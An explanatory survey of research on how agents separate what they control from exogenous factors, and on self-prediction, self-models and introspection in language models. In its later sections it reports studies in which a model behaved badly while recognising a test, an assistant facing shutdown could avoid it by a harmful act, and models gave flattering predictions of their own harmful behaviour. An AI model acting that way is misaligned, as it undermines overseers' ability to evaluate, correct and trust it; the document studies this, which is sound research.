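An agent can leave the exogenous part, x, out of its plans if x affects neither the controllable part nor the reward for any action. It must keep x as context if x changes what an action does or how much it is worth. A van driver can ignore the colour of other people's front doors but has to check the forecast for snow. Rain is exogenous, but an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella still needs to predict it, because the value of carrying one depends on the rain.

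### Removing rewards the agent can't affect

Dietterich and colleagues found that an agent can sometimes ignore part of its reward even when it can't ignore the parts of the world that its actions don't affect. They were motivated by the case of a mobile phone network, in which a controller adjusts the signal strength at which phones switch frequency bands. Its reward falls as the share of users with a poor connection rises. That share depends mostly on how many people are using their phones, so a good adjustment during a busy hour can look worse than a bad one during a quiet hour.

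Suppose the reward is a sum of two terms, r(x) + r(c, x, a), where x is the exogenous part, c is the controllable part and a is the action. The total future reward is then also a sum of two terms, and the one that comes from r(x) is the same for every policy because the agent's actions don't affect x. A policy that maximises the other term is therefore optimal for the whole reward. The agent can't remove the exogenous part this way if it multiplies the reward instead, as a share price multiplies the number of shares sold.

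Removing the exogenous term helps because it removes noise. The number of trials needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the variance of the reward. If demand contributes a variance of 100, everything else contributes 1, and the two are unrelated, removing demand's contribution cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of 101.

It can also do harm. When the agent's own reward tends to be high just as the exogenous reward is low, the two partly cancel, and the total is steadier than the agent's own share. The removal reduces the variance only if

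Var(exogenous) > −2 × Cov(exogenous, controllable)

Dietterich and colleagues built a small system that violates this condition, whose left side is 0.235 and right side is 0.388. As they expected, an agent that knew the true division learned more slowly than one that used the full reward. To their surprise, agents that had to discover the division kept up with the full-reward agent, because they found an exogenous component that the researchers hadn't noticed.

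The algorithms discover the division by searching a record of past transitions for combinations of variables whose next values are no easier to predict when the action and the rest of the state are known. They consider only linear combinations and measure dependence by a kind of correlation, so they can miss more complicated relationships. In a simulator based on five days of data from 105 phone cells, learners using the discovered division reached a level of performance in 165 steps that took an ordinary learner about 255.

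### Inferring the action from its effects

These algorithms start from a short list of measurements, but a robot with a camera gets millions of pixels. One way to get a list of variables from the pixels is to train an *inverse model*. It infers an action from the observations before and after it, rather than predicting the next observation from the action. Clouds moving behind a robot arm don't help to infer the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

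*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) shows that learning to guess the action from two consecutive observations can discard too much information. For example, suppose an agent moves one room clockwise or anticlockwise at each step around a ring of nine rooms, labelled A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C in clockwise order. A move from A to B is always clockwise and a move from A to C is always anticlockwise, so three labels are enough to infer every action. But an agent that knows only the label can't tell which of three rooms it is in.

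Making the model guess the first move from an observation three steps later solves the problem. From the first room, three clockwise moves lead to the fourth room and three anticlockwise moves lead to the seventh. All three rooms are labelled A, so the labels don't show which way the agent set off, and the model has to give the rooms different labels to guess correctly.

Efroni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called PPE. It keeps a list of paths, each a fixed sequence of actions, and lengthens every path by one action at a time. It follows paths picked at random and trains a classifier to predict, from the final observation, which path led there. If the classifier can't distinguish two paths, they lead to the same controllable state, and the algorithm deletes one of them. It ends up with one path to each state it can reach.

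The number of trials the agent needs grows with the square of the product of the number of controllable states and the number of actions. For 50 states and 4 actions, that square is 40,000. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the exogenous part. The guarantee requires that neither part affects the other and that the controllable part is almost deterministic. With 50 controllable states and paths of 20 steps, an action may have an unusual result only about once in 4,000 times. The agent must also be able to return to the same starting point after each trial.

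*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) introduced AC-State, a method that learns from one continuous stream of experience, without restarting. A network predicts the agent's next action from the present observation and one several steps later, using as few distinct states as possible. Without the limit on states, the network could succeed by keeping every pixel. Lamb, Islam and colleagues proved that with unlimited data the method recovers exactly the controllable part, provided that this part is finite and deterministic, the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, and how it chooses actions doesn't depend on the exogenous part.

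AC-State perfectly separated the nine positions of a real robot arm that moved in front of a television, flashing lights and a drinking-bird toy. A model that looked only one step ahead merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, the same kind of mistake as with the A, B, C labels. A network trained to reconstruct the image merged positions that looked alike.

This method groups anything that affects the agent's control with what the agent controls, so an obstacle that blocks the arm belongs in that part even if the arm can't move it. This avoids the risk of discarding something important, but it no longer treats the middle row of the table above as a separate category. For example, traffic that slows a van would be in the same large controllable part as the van's position.

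### Modelling both parts

Two other methods from 2022 train a model of the whole scene and divide it during training. Denoised MDPs, by Tongzhou Wang and colleagues, sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward, and keep only what meets both conditions. They rely on Dietterich and colleagues' assumption that the exogenous part contributes a separate term to the reward. Lamb and colleagues object that this kind of method must learn to model all the distractions before it can discard them.

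Iso-Dream, by Minting Pan and colleagues, makes use of the distractions. It trains one branch of the model on what responds to actions, with the help of an inverse model, and another on what moves by itself. Because the second branch's predictions don't depend on the agent's actions, it can forecast future states before the agent acts, and the agent uses that forecast to choose an action. In a driving simulator, for example, it can predict where other cars will be before the agent decides whether to change lanes. Using the exogenous part as context is helpful when it affects the agent's decision, as traffic does, but wasteful when it doesn't, as with clouds.

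### Knowing the agent and learning the rest

In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) also keep the exogenous part as context, and work out how much experience this saves. They assume the agent already knows how its own part behaves. For instance, a trader knows that buying ten shares adds ten to its holdings, and only has to learn how prices move.

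Such an agent doesn't need to explore, because prices follow the same course whatever it does. It can learn about them while always taking the action that currently looks best. It can also learn about actions it didn't take. If a taxi at the station sees a junction become blocked, it can use this one observation to update its estimates for every position, passenger and move, because the junction would have become blocked wherever the taxi was.

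Maran and colleagues measure learning performance by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses by not having the best policy from the start. In the example with 50 controllable states, 1,000 exogenous states and 4 actions, the main term of the guaranteed limit on regret for standard algorithms is proportional to the square root of 1,000 × 50 × 4. For theirs, it is proportional to the square root of 1,000, apart from logarithmic factors, which makes it about 14 times smaller. They also proved that no algorithm can remove the factor of the square root of 1,000.

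This seems to contradict Efroni and colleagues, whose bound depends only on the controllable part of the world, not the exogenous part. But the two results concern opposite problems. PPE has to learn what its actions do and can ignore the rest of the world, while Maran and colleagues' trader already knows what its actions do and has to learn about everything else.

In a simulated city with three junctions that became blocked at random, their planning algorithm reached the best policy within the first few episodes, while the standard one needed thousands. In a share-selling task with 101 levels of holdings and 1,000 prices, another version settled within 10 to 100 episodes. PPO, a widely used deep learning method, eventually earned about as much but learned less steadily. These comparisons somewhat favour the new algorithms because those algorithms are given half of the model in advance.

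### Comparing an action with doing nothing

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) try to separate the controllable variables from each other as well as from the rest of the world. Their example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for warm or cold light. The lamp sometimes flickers or changes colour by itself, so to find out what a switch does, you compare what happens after pressing it with what happens after doing nothing.

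Suppose the power and the colour each change on their own 5 percent of the time, and pressing the power switch makes the power change 95 percent of the time. The power is then 19 times as likely to change after a press as after doing nothing. The colour is equally likely to change in both cases, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't affect the comparison. A method called ACF trains a network to estimate these ratios from images, using a separate term for each hidden variable.

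They proved that the network recovers the true variables, up to relabelling and rescaling, if each variable has an action that affects it separately and the network attributes each action's effect to a single variable. On image versions of three standard tasks, including the taxi and a maze with a locked door, ACF recovered the variables better than earlier methods. ACF needs an action that does nothing, which is available to a robot arm on a table but not to an aeroplane in flight.

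*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) gets good results with a much simpler method. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, one network predicts the next list from the current list and the action, and an inverse model guesses the action from the two lists. The loss is the error in predicting the next list plus a weighted error in guessing the action. With the first error alone, the encoder could give every image the same list, which would make the next list easy to predict but useless. The inverse model prevents this because identical lists give no information about the action.

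Training the encoder on moving dots showed what it kept. With two dots under separate control, the lists varied in four independent directions, two for each dot. They varied in only two when the dots moved together under one control, and also when one dot was controlled and the other wandered at random. In the random case, the encoder had dropped the wandering dot, because representing it would have made the next list harder to predict without helping to guess the action. In another test, a triangle could move under control but rotated at random. A decoder trained to draw what the encoder had kept drew a blurred average of all the triangle's orientations.

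In simulation, the method roughly matched its main rival on three two-dimensional planning tasks. On a three-dimensional task, moving a cube with a robot arm, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the rival. No theorem guarantees such results. The inverse model uses only states one step apart, and the A, B, C labels would satisfy both of the method's losses, since the next label follows from the present one and the move. The encoder apparently didn't learn such a solution because neighbouring positions look alike and a smooth map of them was easier to learn. That may not be true in every environment.

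### Finding the self in Pong

The methods described so far look for what the agent controls. The program MARTI-5 (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025) looks only for the agent's own body. It plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout, and receives the 128 bytes of the game's memory instead of the picture. It is not told which byte holds the position of its paddle.

Pivovarov and Shumsky start from the idea that one's own body is the most predictable and controllable part of what one senses. The program picks the tenth of the bytes that change most, about 13 of them, and for each one computes

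log₂ [ P(next value | present value, action) / P(next value | present value) ]

The program measures how many bits knowing the action adds to the accuracy of the prediction. If the average over several thousand steps is at least 1 bit, the program accepts the candidate byte as part of itself. Otherwise it deletes the candidate. In the trained program shown, only one candidate survives. One group of modules then chooses the most promising next state of the game, and another group votes for the action that has most often moved the paddle to its position in that state.

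After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points. Random play loses by 20.4, and an earlier version of the program, which couldn't find its paddle, lost by 15.8. An average human loses by 3, and DQN, a neural network from 2015, wins by 20. On Breakout, MARTI-5 scored 50, the average human 31 and DQN 168. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that MARTI-5 beats average human performance on both games, but by their own figures it does so only on Breakout. The improvement over the earlier version suggests that finding the paddle helped, though a fairer test would disable only that ability.

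The criterion itself can be tested on simple cases. Predictability does no work in it, because a clock is perfectly predictable and knowing the agent's action adds nothing. What counts is the difference the action makes, and that can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself. The lamp machine shows what follows:

| What the machine watches | Bits the action adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | 0 | Not self |
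| Its own lamp, with random commands | 1 | Self |
| Its own lamp, with random commands that work 90 percent of the time | 0.53 | Not self |
| Its own lamp, with commands that alternate | 0 | Not self |

In the last row, the lamp's present state is enough to predict the effect of the next command, so the command adds no information and the machine fails to recognise the lamp even though it controls it completely. A better threshold would help with the unreliable lamp, but no threshold can help with the alternating one. In general, the more predictable an agent's behaviour is, the harder it is to detect its control with this test.

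*Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to generate a future frame of a scene, given a robot's planned actions. The network splits its description of the scene into a large part that it carries forward unchanged and a small part, 32 of 2,048 numbers in the main experiments, that it updates from the actions. Because the small part can't hold much, the network's predictions are best when that part describes whatever the actions predict most reliably, which is usually the robot's body. When the robot trained on a task from the start, its purposeful movements were too similar for the network to learn what the body could do, so Nunes and colleagues began with 25,000 steps of random movement.

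With this addition, the method improved learning on most of the simulated tasks tested. In a separate test on recordings of a real robot arm pushing objects at random, the network predicted the arm's movements and ignored the objects on the table. It also treated a tool in the robot's grip as part of the robot. Earlier methods needed someone to mark the robot's outline in the images, and that outline would be out of date as soon as the robot picked something up. But limiting the network's capacity only encourages it to represent the robot and doesn't guarantee that it will. A pendulum swinging regularly in the background would also be easy to predict, and might take up some of that capacity.

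### Things that become controllable later

Most of these tests measure what an action changes at the next step, averaged over past experience. Both the one-step limit and the averaging make it hard to identify a locked door as controllable. Suppose an agent has the key and stands at the door in 2 percent of its steps. In those steps its action determines whether the door opens, which contributes one bit, and in the other steps it has no effect on the door. The average is 0.02 bits, so the door looks exogenous. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant variables aren't controllable in a single step.

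Ivashkov and colleagues' results include a milder case. In one of their tasks, the agent pushes a block that it can affect only by touch. A second network could recover 88 percent of the variation in the block's orientation from their encoder's output, compared with 99 percent from the output of the rival encoder, which doesn't favour what actions reveal. Their encoder also represents the block's orientation less well than the agent's own position.

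Looking several steps ahead helps only if the agent reaches the door. Lamb and colleagues built a maze in which a third of the actions sent the agent back to its starting corner. Random movement left most of the maze unexplored. When the agent instead used what it had learned to plan routes to places it had rarely visited, it reached every part. Their proof still does not cover irreversible changes, such as a fall that leaves a robot permanently stuck.

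If an agent's encoder discards a variable, the agent also cannot detect when that variable becomes controllable. For example, if the encoder drops a lamp from every image and someone then connects the lamp to the agent's motor, the agent has no data that would reveal the change. A system that keeps the exogenous part as context can at least detect that its forecasts of the lamp have started to fail.

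### Other agents who respond

By definition, the agent's actions don't affect the exogenous part, even through other variables. Other agents are rarely exogenous. At the narrow bridge, each driver reacts to the other. In Pong, the opponent's paddle hardly depends on the agent's last action, so MARTI-5 doesn't classify it as part of the self. But the opponent follows the ball, which the agent hits. The paddle isn't exogenous either, because its position depends on what the agent did a few seconds earlier.

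Maran and colleagues assume that their trader is too small to move prices. Suppose a larger trader sells 100 shares in ten lots of ten, expecting 10 dollars a share, and each lot permanently lowers the price by 5 cents. The trader receives 977.50 dollars instead of 1,000. This price effect is easy to account for, because the loss depends only on how many shares the trader has already sold. The trader can subtract the loss from the reward and still treat the underlying price as exogenous, a method that Maran and colleagues take from earlier work on trading.

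The repair fails if other traders notice the pattern and sell first. The price then depends on what they expect the trader to do, and no fixed correction covers every strategy it might adopt. Learning from actions not taken also becomes misleading, since it assumes that prices would have been the same if the trader had acted differently. In the example with 1,000 exogenous states, moving all of them into the controllable part requires the table with 10 billion entries again.

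Lamb and colleagues' test with other agents avoids this difficulty. They put nine agents in separate mazes, and AC-State correctly kept the position of one agent and discarded those of the other eight. None of the eight could see or reach that agent.

### Correlation that looks like control

Suppose it rains in half of all hours, at random, and an agent has a barometer that always correctly predicts the next hour's weather. The agent picks up an umbrella whenever the barometer falls. Its action then reveals whether it will rain, which the present weather doesn't, so the action adds exactly one bit to the forecast. MARTI-5's rule therefore wrongly counts the rain as part of the agent. An inverse model makes the same mistake, because rain in the later observation is strong evidence that the agent picked up the umbrella.

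The formula conditions on the action when it should treat the action as an intervention. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that their encoder may keep uncontrollable features if the recorded actions were chosen in response to those features, and the guarantee for AC-State assumes that they were not. That assumption is hard to meet in recordings of people, who choose most of their actions in response to things they can't control.

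If the barometer reading was recorded, an analyst can include it in the exogenous part and compare only hours with the same reading. The umbrella then adds nothing to the forecast. The method of Dietterich and colleagues would handle the problem this way, but it fails if the agent had information that was not recorded.

Random actions can show what an agent controls even if we don't know what the agent knew when it acted. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella finds that rain follows equally often either way. In Lamb and colleagues' version, an agent setting out for a distant part of the maze takes one random action and then follows its plan, and the inverse model has to predict only the random action. The plan takes the agent to places it would seldom reach by chance, and because the first action is random, the agent's prior knowledge can't explain a link between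 that action and what follows.

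## Self-prediction in language models

An agent can learn what it controls by taking random actions, but a language model takes no actions during *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. It learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing documents, so its predictions can't change what comes next. In *post-training*, developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks as an assistant. Once people use the model, it has to predict a mixture of its own words and other people's, and nothing in pretraining required it to tell the two apart.

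### How a text predictor comes to act

One influential view treats a pretrained model as a *simulator*, which can continue the words of any character but isn't any of them. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that simulators tend to become more like agents. Active inference involves both revising predictions and acting to make them come true. Pretraining does only the first, but the second is also possible because people publish a model's outputs online, carry out plans it writes and adopt its ways of explaining things. This changes the text that later models learn from.

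A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) explains that language models had no such immediate feedback because developers trained a new model only about once a year. The paper predicted that three developments would close this gap, each providing faster feedback than the one before. New models would learn from text written by older ones, developers would fine-tune models on conversations with users, and eventually a model would learn continuously from users' replies.

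Agents that use tools have a faster feedback loop. When a coding agent runs a command, it receives the result as text and can use it to choose the next command. This loop operates within a single task and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. If developers also train the model by rewarding it for completing such tasks, the results of its actions change its weights too. Kulveit and colleagues count both as minimal versions of the loop, because what a model does for its users may still never affect its later training.

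They expect a tighter feedback loop to make models more aware of themselves. Someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras could use their hair colour to work out which figure is them, but waving a hand would work better. This argument is good for agents that see the results of their actions, but weaker for models that only read their predecessors' text. Such a model could learn to predict that text as it would any other author's, without connecting the author with itself.

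The second expected effect is that models will pull the world towards their predictions. Suppose writers explain a formula in a certain way 60 percent of the time, and a model always gives the more common explanation. If 30 percent of new text comes from the model, that explanation's share rises to 72 percent. If people copy the new mix and the next model behaves the same way, the share rises to 80 percent, and another round raises it to 86. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the model needs no goal for this to happen. But the shift does depend on the model always giving the more common explanation. If it gave each explanation as often as it predicted writers would, the share would stay at 60 percent despite the feedback.

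The post calls its claim that models can act "borderline obvious", expresses moderate confidence in its account of the feedback loop, and describes its predictions as speculative. Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference system without built-in preferences would act mostly to make its surroundings more predictable. In animals, fixed beliefs serve as these preferences, such as an expectation of normal body temperature. A language model would have to get something similar from post-training or its instructions.

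### Defining actions and goals by belief

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, accepts that post-training does this and tries to describe the resulting agent without giving it a reward or utility function. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it leads a person to reach for the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on the person's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't, because the person thinks it unlikely.

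The first definition is too broad, because the belief about being hydrated also helps to make itself true, although it describes a consequence of drinking and not an action. The post therefore separates the predictor's beliefs from its *actuator*, whatever turns those beliefs into movement or text. It defines the predictor's actions as the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that forms a Markov blanket between its other beliefs and the actuator. Suppose the lamp machine believes that its left lamp will be on, that the room will be bright and that a visitor will stay to read. All three beliefs help to make themselves true, but the motor responds only to the first. Someone who knows the first belief learns nothing more about the motor from the other two, so only the first is an action.

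This handles the glass of water but not every case. If someone wired the motor in reverse, the lamp would go off whenever the machine expected it to be on, and vice versa. The machine's belief would completely determine the lamp's state, yet the machine would have no actions, because the belief would never make itself true. The definition of a goal is also both too broad and too narrow. It includes "There will be a dirty glass", which is probable and depends on drinking, though few people drink in order to dirty a glass. It leaves out a young athlete's hope of an Olympic medal, because the athlete thinks a medal unlikely. The post acknowledges the second problem and suggests that long-term goals work like the drives in a belief web.

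The post argues that language models will develop self-models because, like the drivers at the narrow bridge, they deal with others who are predicting them. Post-training rewards models for meeting users' expectations, including expectations about the model itself. This is a reason to expect some self-modelling, but it doesn't show that the self-model has the structure in the definitions. The post doesn't identify the beliefs, the actuator or the blanket in any real network, and it says a full mathematical theory is still missing.

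Its boldest claim is that language models have no goals beneath their predictions and that "it's just prediction all the way down". A difficulty is that a model's forecast of its own next token can't be wrong in the usual way. If it gives a token a probability of 0.3 and samples from its own probabilities, that token appears 30 percent of the time. Any other number would be just as accurate, as with Bob's confidence at the edge of the chasm. Accuracy therefore can't explain why the model produces one token rather than another, so the explanation has to come from its training.

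The post's main evidence is a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team about Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests of its ethics, the model often noted that the situation was artificial and still behaved badly. When it described the situation as an evaluation, it behaved badly about a quarter of the time. It misbehaved more readily when it took the test for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. The post suggests that the model continues whichever story seems most coherent. But a model that had learned to give testers what they seemed to want would behave in much the same way.

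### Which self the model predicts

A person's self-model has an obvious subject, but a language model's could describe several things. *The Artificial Self*, a paper from March 2026, lists six:

- the weights
- a persona, the character that the model presents
- a single conversation
- the model together with its tools and memory
- a line of successive models
- all the copies running at one time

The meaning of a situation depends on which of these boundaries a system uses. If a developer replaces a model with a newer version, the replacement is the end of a system that identifies with its weights, but only the next stage for one that identifies with the whole line of models.

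One experiment tested whether the way an AI assistant's identity is described affects its behaviour. The assistant was inside a company, had a goal to pursue, and learned that it was about to be shut down, which it could avoid by doing something harmful. The researchers varied both the goal and the description of the assistant's identity in its instructions. Changing the identity affected its choices about as much as changing the goal.

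This shows that the boundary matters, but the comparison depends on which goals and identities the researchers chose, since a wider range of goals might have had a larger effect. It doesn't show that the model has a self apart from its instructions, because a simulator would also behave differently if its instructions described a different character.

Other results suggest that models don't have a settled answer about where the self ends. In the paper, models generally preferred coherent identities, but a model's description of itself could shift with the other person's assumptions, even in a conversation about something else. A follow-up post, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, gave models self-contradictory identities and offered them coherent ones instead. Some consistently preferred to keep the contradictory identity, though the pattern was weaker in more capable models such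 as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers haven't agreed on the boundary either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed the assistant persona as the object of moral concern, and itself proposes a "functional self" that two separate systems could share.

### Asking a model what it would do

People's accounts of themselves are useful partly because they know things about themselves that observers don't. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a language model should meet the same standard by describing itself better than another model could with the same information. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and training a second on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, as *Agentic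 Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own underlying probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

Newer tests also give conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data about themselves and about each other. Training greatly improved their predictions, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, the other models all came from different families, so this advantage might arise because a model is more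 similar to itself than to those models, without any special access to its internal state.

The largest of these tests is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 versions of language models from six companies behaved on nine sets of tests, then asked the models to predict the results. In one set, for example, each model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many school and university subjects. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the model's actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

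| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its past results | 0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing the same results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
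| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the models' predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. Their answers about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The word "you" did make the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models that worked from a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

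This is strong evidence for a rival account of what models say about themselves, in which they have learned from human writing how people talk about selves and how AI assistants are supposed to behave, and repeat it without consulting any separate model of themselves. On the tests where agents had to follow a company's policies, up to 97 percent of the measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so there was something for the models to know about themselves. But weak predictions on those tests may only mean that a long interaction is hard to predict from its opening. The models' answers contained a little information that other models' behaviour didn't, though this could come from reading the questions well. Larger models did no better at describing themselves, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

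Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before training. Repeated retraining might still produce an accurate self-description if each round changed the behaviour little enough.

### Detecting a planted thought

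A different kind of experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether the model can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found the pattern of activity that goes with a particular word, such as "dust", by recording the model's activity just before it talked about dust and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activity and asked whether it detected anything.

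The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the planted word about 20 percent of the time, and it had to do so before writing anything that gave the word away. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a thought. Planting words also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. These checks matter because models tend to answer yes when asked whether they have detected something, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns.

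Most trials failed, some in strange ways. In one trial with the word "ocean" planted, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The word had influenced the answer even though the model denied detecting it. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, looked for a simpler explanation of the successes. They added trials in which they planted no thought and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain word. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported a planted thought in these trials too. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only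 that something is unusual. They couldn't run this test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, so Claude may do better.

They found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels based on their own internal activity. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

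### Recognising one's own words

Detecting that something is unusual can help separate self from world, even though it may be poor introspection. The nervous system seems to use a similar method when it gives less weight to a touch that matches its prediction. A language model could classify text as its own when the words match those it would have produced.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence of this without asking models about themselves. They gave five post-trained models the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers and measured its uncertainty about the next token at each point. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. In the largest models, with about 70 billion weights, the difference was roughly 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token, while in models with about 2 billion it was close to zero. A pretrained version of Llama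 showed no such difference when reading the same texts.

The effect appeared in stages. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a model whose developers released versions from several points in its training. The pretrained version treated its own text like anyone else's. After training on example answers, it was less uncertain about its own text, but only where the text appeared as the assistant's words. After training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, it was less uncertain about its own text wherever that text appeared. Reinforcement learning then widened the difference. So in these tests, learning to predict text wasn't enough for the model to distinguish its own words. But the distinction appeared before the model had learned from the results of its own outputs, which is earlier than we would expect from the argument about closing the loop.

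Surprise seems to be part of the mechanism. G. and Lindsey found a pattern of activity inside the model that tracks how unlikely the latest token was. When they strengthened it, the model became less certain about what would follow. A model rarely writes words that it rated as unlikely, so its predictions stay confident as it writes. A system that relied on this signal alone could mistake a famous quotation for its own words, because the quotation is also predictable and the signal doesn't record who wrote it.

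Models can also report that someone else has written the start of their answer, apparently through a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reported that the opening wasn't its own. When they replaced its stored record of the question with the record from a prompt that asked it to describe haggis, it accepted the words as its own. In all eight subjects they tried, substituting the wrong record also made the model say it hadn't chosen answers that it had in fact chosen freely. In Lindsey's earlier experiment, Claude usually said it hadn't intended an out-of-place word such as "bread", but it was more likely to call the word intentional if Lindsey had planted the idea of bread beforehand. Planting the idea afterwards had no such effect.

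G. and Lindsey interpret their result as showing that the model compares the answer with a stored intention. But their replacement also changed the record of the question, so the model may only have detected that the answer didn't fit the question. Lindsey's experiment is better evidence for a stored intention, since it left the question unchanged and the model could still copy the accompanying sentence.

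These results are hard to explain as repetition of human talk about selves. A model doesn't need to have read about selfhood to become more confident when it reads its own words, and this difference in confidence appears without any question about the self. The rival account seems to explain most of what models say when asked to describe their own behaviour, but it doesn't explain how they process their own text.

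A model may also recognise text as its own without knowing what that text can change. For example, it might recognise its own guess and still treat it as evidence, which is the delusion that comes from conditioning on one's own outputs. G. and Lindsey used fairly simple prompts and models much less capable than the best available. They didn't test agents carrying out tasks, whose context mixes their own words with files, web pages and the results of their commands.
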